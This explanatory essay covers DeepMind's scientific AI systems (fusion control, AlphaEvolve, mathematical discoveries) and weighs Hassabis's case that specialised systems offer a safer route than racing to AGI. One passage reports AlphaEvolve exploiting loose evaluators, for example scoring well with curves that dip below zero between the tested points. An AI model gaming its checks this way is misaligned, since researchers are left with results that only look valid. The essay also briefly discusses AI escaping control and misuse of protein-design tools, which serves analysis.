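The magnetic controller does much less for the goal on Hassabis's list, which was cheap, clean energy. A fusion power station has to keep its plasma hot and dense long enough to produce far more energy than it puts in. In 1997 the JET tokamak in England produced about two thirds as much fusion power as the heating power it used. A power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to breed tritium (one of its fuels), and electricity at a price customers will pay, none of which a magnetic controller can supply.

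Control may contribute more by preventing disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and dumps its energy into the machine. Other groups have published much of the work on this. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), by a Princeton-led team, deals with an instability that can cause disruptions. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) covers how to shut a plasma down safely. That team came from MIT, EPFL and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC.

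Commonwealth is also DeepMind's main way to work on a larger machine. The two announced a partnership in October 2025 built around TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator. They planned to use it to look for the settings that would get the most power out of SPARC, and to train controllers that manage the heat reaching its walls. SPARC is meant to produce more fusion power than its plasma absorbs. Google has invested in Commonwealth and agreed to buy electricity from its first planned power station, so its interest is financial as well as scientific. When the partnership began, Commonwealth expected to start SPARC in 2027. Until SPARC runs, nobody can say how much DeepMind's methods add.

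### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches the space of computer programs. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple first program, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The evaluator serves as both simulator and objective function, so the user doesn't need a large collection of solved examples.

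Georgiev, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare AlphaEvolve's process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt, and Gemini suggests changes to the code. The evaluator scores the results, and the best ones join the pool for the next round. Always choosing the top scorer would soon fill the pool with near-copies, so AlphaEvolve also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One keeps separate populations of programs, and the other keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one.

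The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that accounts for much of the computing in modern AI. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids the way it is taught in school takes 8 multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs more additions. A 4-by-4 grid can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid whose entries are themselves 2-by-2 grids, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

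AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, and that program found the 48-multiplication one. The evaluator scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its best method needed. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra.

Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. One from 1970 takes 46, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of grids. The method therefore can't be applied to grids within grids, which is where the reductions build up. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method has neither restriction. Within about a month, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had adapted it to work without complex numbers.

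The practical gain is modest. Applied six times to multiply grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but computers also spend time on additions and moving data. In theory, it lowers the exponent, which measures how the work grows with the size of the grid, from 2.81 to 2.79. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, and in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

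### AlphaEvolve inside Google

The savings at Google are less elegant but probably worth more. According to DeepMind's 2025 paper, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's uses.

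These are Google's own figures, and outsiders can't audit its data centres. But the company had used the scheduling rule in production for more than a year before announcing the result, which is better evidence that it works than a benchmark score. No other project in this section has produced a useful result that is already in daily use on such a scale.

The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The system also gets strong results at low cost from models that anyone can download.

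### Sixty-seven mathematics problems

Georgiev, the leading mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve more broadly, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found the best arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

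A construction is usually only part of a mathematical result. AlphaEvolve can show that an arrangement with a certain score exists, but a high score doesn't prove that no better arrangement is possible. In some cases the team passed AlphaEvolve's constructions to two other DeepMind systems, one to find a proof and another to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

AlphaEvolve struggled with some number theory problems even after the mathematicians gave it expert hints, perhaps because small changes to a program gave little indication of whether it was getting closer to a solution. It also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none, as one would expect if the conjectures are true.

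AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. If an evaluator checks that a curve stays above zero by testing a thousand points, a program can get a high score with a curve that dips below zero between them. Georgiev, Tao and colleagues ran into loopholes like this and had to tighten their checks, for example by using exact arithmetic. GNoME's trouble with disorder is similar, since an ordered crystal at absolute zero scores well on an objective that leaves out heat. The mathematicians could fix their evaluator quickly, but a version of DFT that handled disorder properly would take too much computation to run on millions of crystals.

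Writing a good evaluator can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring rules led to valid solutions. They noticed many of these constraints only after AlphaEvolve returned an answer that violated them.

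## Is scientific AI a step towards AGI, and a safer way to deliver benefits?

One claim about projects like AlphaFold is that building them brings AGI closer. A separate claim is that they give people the benefits of AI with less danger. Either claim could be true without the other, but they are in slight tension because anything that brings AGI closer also brings its dangers closer.

### What Hassabis has said

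In an August 2025 interview with The Guardian, Hassabis said that if he'd had his way he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold ...". Crouse (2025) reported the interview in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him and asked what the world had gained and lost. His reply, in the transcript on Versolexis, describes the path he would have preferred in much more detail.

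In Hassabis's ideal world, the best scientists would have built AGI together at something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run jointly. They would have made sure they understood each step, which might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, researchers could have used the same general algorithms to build many narrow systems like AlphaFold for medicine, energy and materials, so people would not have had to wait for AGI to see benefits. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June, Hassabis put the delay at maybe ten years. He also said he expects AGI around 2030, so the slower path would have reached it in about 2040, or 2050 if it took two decades longer.

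In both interviews, Hassabis describes a path not taken, in which researchers would break off "bits" of the general work as specialised systems. He says these systems would have made it easier to wait. He does not claim in either interview that AlphaFold was a step towards AGI, or that specialised systems are always safe. The Guardian remark falls well short of a complete safety strategy.

### How methods pass between specialised and general systems

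DeepMind's game programs are the best evidence that work on narrow systems can lead to more general ones. AlphaGo learned from human games and had a few facts about Go built in, such as the symmetry of the board. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules, and removing the expert knowledge made the method general enough to learn chess as well as Go. It played 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random, trained a new version on the results, and repeated the cycle. Hassabis told Abram that 16 or 17 rounds took it from random play to better than the world champion in both games.

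Hassabis now wants to bring these ideas back into models like Gemini. A model that has learned how the world works could use search to plan, much as AlphaZero uses it to look ahead in a game. He says nobody has fully solved this yet.

AlphaFold is a weaker example, because much of its design came from general AI research. Its network relies on attention, the central technique in transformers. Google researchers invented transformers for language, and Gemini, Claude and GPT are also built on them. Similarly, OpenAI derived GPT-4b micro, a protein model, from its GPT models, and found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do. In both cases, a specialised model used methods from general AI. AlphaEvolve's discoveries did help a general model by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, but this saved money without giving Gemini new abilities.

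Hassabis's complaint about the chess computer Deep Blue also applies in part to AlphaFold. Deep Blue couldn't even play noughts and crosses, and he concluded that the intelligence was in the minds of its programmers, who had solved chess and then implemented the solution. AlphaFold learned from data, but it can't play noughts and crosses either. In the *Daedalus* interview by Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says he expects foundation models, large general models such as Gemini, to form the backbone of any AGI, perhaps with a few more breakthroughs on the level of transformers. On that view, AlphaFold looks more like an early by-product of research towards AGI than a stage of it.

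### Do general-purpose models make specialised systems unnecessary?

In late 2026 general-purpose models produced several results of the kind DeepMind had once built specialised systems to find. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after the announcement.

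That same month OpenAI's proof settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, a problem on which AlphaEvolve had made only modest progress. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of class groups. According to Radar Digital, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, a general-purpose model.

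Laboratories now have much less reason to build a separate system for each mathematical problem. Lean gives any model an objective that is very hard to game, and a general model can use it just as well as a specialised one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that these models design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to a target, and 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) did. In the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, 19% of designs bound, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Specialised models also supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to test, so the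 experiment measured the combined performance of GPT-6.2 and those models.

GPT-6.2 did better at modifying proteins that already worked. When it rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but that result still needs laboratory confirmation.

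The gap in protein design may close soon, but biology will probably remain slower than mathematics because it depends on laboratory work (Axios, *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, 2025). Even if general models eventually replace every specialised system, the specialised ones may have been worth building, since AlphaFold 2 was ready six years before GPT-6.2.

### Solving a conjecture and posing one

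Hassabis has a higher standard for AGI than solving hard problems. In the *Daedalus* interview he says that current systems lack true creativity, by which he means the ability to come up with a meaningful conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks this is much more difficult than solving a hard problem. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the distinction still holds because Riemann posed it.

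It is less sharp than it was, though. In August 2026 staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Anthropic reports that Claude raised this to 67.2%. TechSpot describes the human input as largely encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the work showed that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

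Switching to a more promising problem is part of deciding what to work on, which is a small step towards posing a new problem. But the bound Claude improved was already a well-known target. The matrix multiplication result is also a partial exception. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so OpenAI's system had to find the right statement as well as its proof.

Hassabis's 1910 test requires much more than this. By 1910 physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. A model trained only on knowledge up to that year would have to combine these and propose that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Hassabis's answer to whether today's systems could do this is "clearly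 no", though he doesn't cite an experiment.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1910 than today's models train on, so a model might fail for lack of data. And a researcher who asked it for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would give away much of the answer in the question. Perhaps for these reasons, Hassabis wouldn't rely on one success. He wants several, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go, along with exhaustive tests for gaps in the system's abilities. Even then, mathematicians may need years to agree that a new conjecture matters.

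### The safety argument, reconstructed

Hassabis doesn't set out the safety case step by step in these interviews. The version below is a reconstruction, and he might not accept every line of it:

1. Specialised systems bring large benefits.
2. They are less dangerous than general agents.
3. Their benefits ease the pressure to hurry to AGI.
4. A laboratory can keep to this course under competition.

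AlphaFold supports the claim about benefits well in basic biology, but so far poorly in medicine. Abram told Hassabis that she had struggled to find a drug whose development AlphaFold had helped speed up. He replied that the work was still mostly at the stage of understanding disease, and his favourite example, the nuclear pore, was from fundamental biology. At Stanford he said that there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the field had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and do it. The claim rests heavily on one system and a reasonable hope that others will follow.

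Whether specialised systems are less dangerous depends on the type of danger. Hassabis told Abram that he worries about people misusing AI and about AI escaping human control. AlphaFold raises less concern about control, because it only takes in a sequence and returns a shape. Misuse is harder to rule out. Software that helps a scientist design a useful protein might help someone else design a harmful one, and a narrow model receives no information about its user's intentions, so it can't easily be made to refuse.

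General-purpose models make this worse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model with its biological content filters turned off. The model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein design workflows. If a general model can operate a specialised tool for people who couldn't use it themselves, then even an unchanged tool that was fairly safe on release can become more dangerous later.

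The argument is weakest for specialised systems that improve computing. Hassabis told Abram that making matrix multiplication just 5% faster would save much of the tens of billions of dollars that companies spend on training. He also mentioned AlphaChip, a DeepMind system that helps lay out computer chips. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve are unlikely to go rogue themselves, but cheaper training and better chips help laboratories build the general systems that might.

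Simple arithmetic supports the claim about pressure. Suppose AGI would bring benefits worth *B* a year and specialised systems bring *b*. Each year of delaying AGI then means losing *B − b*. If specialised systems could deliver half of AGI's benefits, the loss from waiting would be half what it would be without them, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

This reasoning is sound for someone deciding on behalf of everyone, but nobody is in that position. Hassabis blames the rush on commercial rivalry and the contest between the United States and China, and a cure for cancer wouldn't end either. A cure might even add to the pressure to move fast. He wants more AlphaFolds partly to show the public why AI researchers are excited, and people who have seen AI cure a disease may have less patience with a laboratory that wants to slow down.

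### Why stop at AGI, or before it?

Advocates of "tool AI", such as the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, want AI that people control and use for particular purposes. They cite AlphaFold as evidence that society could have many of the benefits without building AGI at all. Hassabis has always wanted AGI, but he thinks specialised systems would have made a longer wait for it acceptable.

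Hassabis also talks about tools, which can hide his disagreement with tool AI advocates. At Stanford he recommended building the first systems as "intelligent tools", by which he meant AGI without consciousness. Society could then use those tools to study consciousness, and decide afterwards whether to build anything that seems conscious. A tool AI advocate would already object to building the AGI.

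Much depends on whether important problems remain that only general systems can solve. The 2026 proofs support Hassabis's position, since a general-purpose model proved the Riemann hypothesis without anyone having to build a specialised system for number theory, as AlphaFold was for protein structure. Tool AI advocates can reply that a system doesn't need freedom to act in the world to prove theorems, so it could have broad knowledge and little autonomy. This seems right in principle, but in practice autonomy saves researchers time, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist already has a good deal of it. Someone would have to decide how much autonomy to allow and then persuade competitors to accept the same limit.

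### Could one laboratory keep to the course?

DeepMind came closer than most to trying. In November 2022 Hassabis told a TIME journalist, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. According to Crouse, Hassabis thinks leading laboratories already had similar systems but held them back because of flaws such as hallucinations (confident false statements). He admits the laboratories were too close to their own technology to see how useful people would find it.

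Google declared a "code red", fearing for its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He became responsible for Gemini and for consumer products that he had spent little time on.

At Stanford, Hassabis described the race between AI laboratories as a prisoners' dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all the laboratories took more care, but any one of them can gain an advantage by releasing sooner. Such a race can start without bad intentions. Hassabis says even OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as something of a research experiment and didn't expect it to spread as it did.

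He also concedes that public release had benefits. Progress is faster, and anyone can use AI that is perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have. Society can adjust in steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users also improve safety by finding faults that no internal testing would, and the CERN-like path would have needed another way to get that benefit.

This history is strong evidence that one laboratory cannot hold back alone. DeepMind had a rich parent company and a leader who favoured patience, and its plan still changed within months of a rival's success. A laboratory whose parent didn't depend on a search engine might have held back longer, but it would have needed someone else to pay for its computers.

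Hassabis seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since he now proposes collective rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most advanced models. Laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. The proposal is now on the site of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that don't represent Google's official view. It is more modest than a CERN, because the companies would keep competing. A US body could keep a Chinese model out of the American market, but it couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from building one.

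### The 2026 departures and Hassabis's new role

In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also moved there. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes employees who attribute the wider departures to rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. None of these reasons implies that specialised science had stopped being worthwhile, but three people who built AlphaFold, the best-known specialised system, now work for a company known mainly for general-purpose AI.

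Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August. Google's account, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says Hassabis wanted time for the big picture, including the future of AGI, and for Isomorphic Labs. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over running it day to day and reports to Pichai.

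Three engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California that took away some of DeepMind's independence. They also blamed delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model on a failure to give coding enough priority. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Only three engineers spoke, all anonymously, and Google had an obvious interest in playing down the change, so neither account settles why Hassabis moved.

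Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Kavukcuoglu said his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that the laboratory had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis can now give more time to drug discovery, the use of AI he has always put first, but he has less direct control over how fast Google builds its general models.
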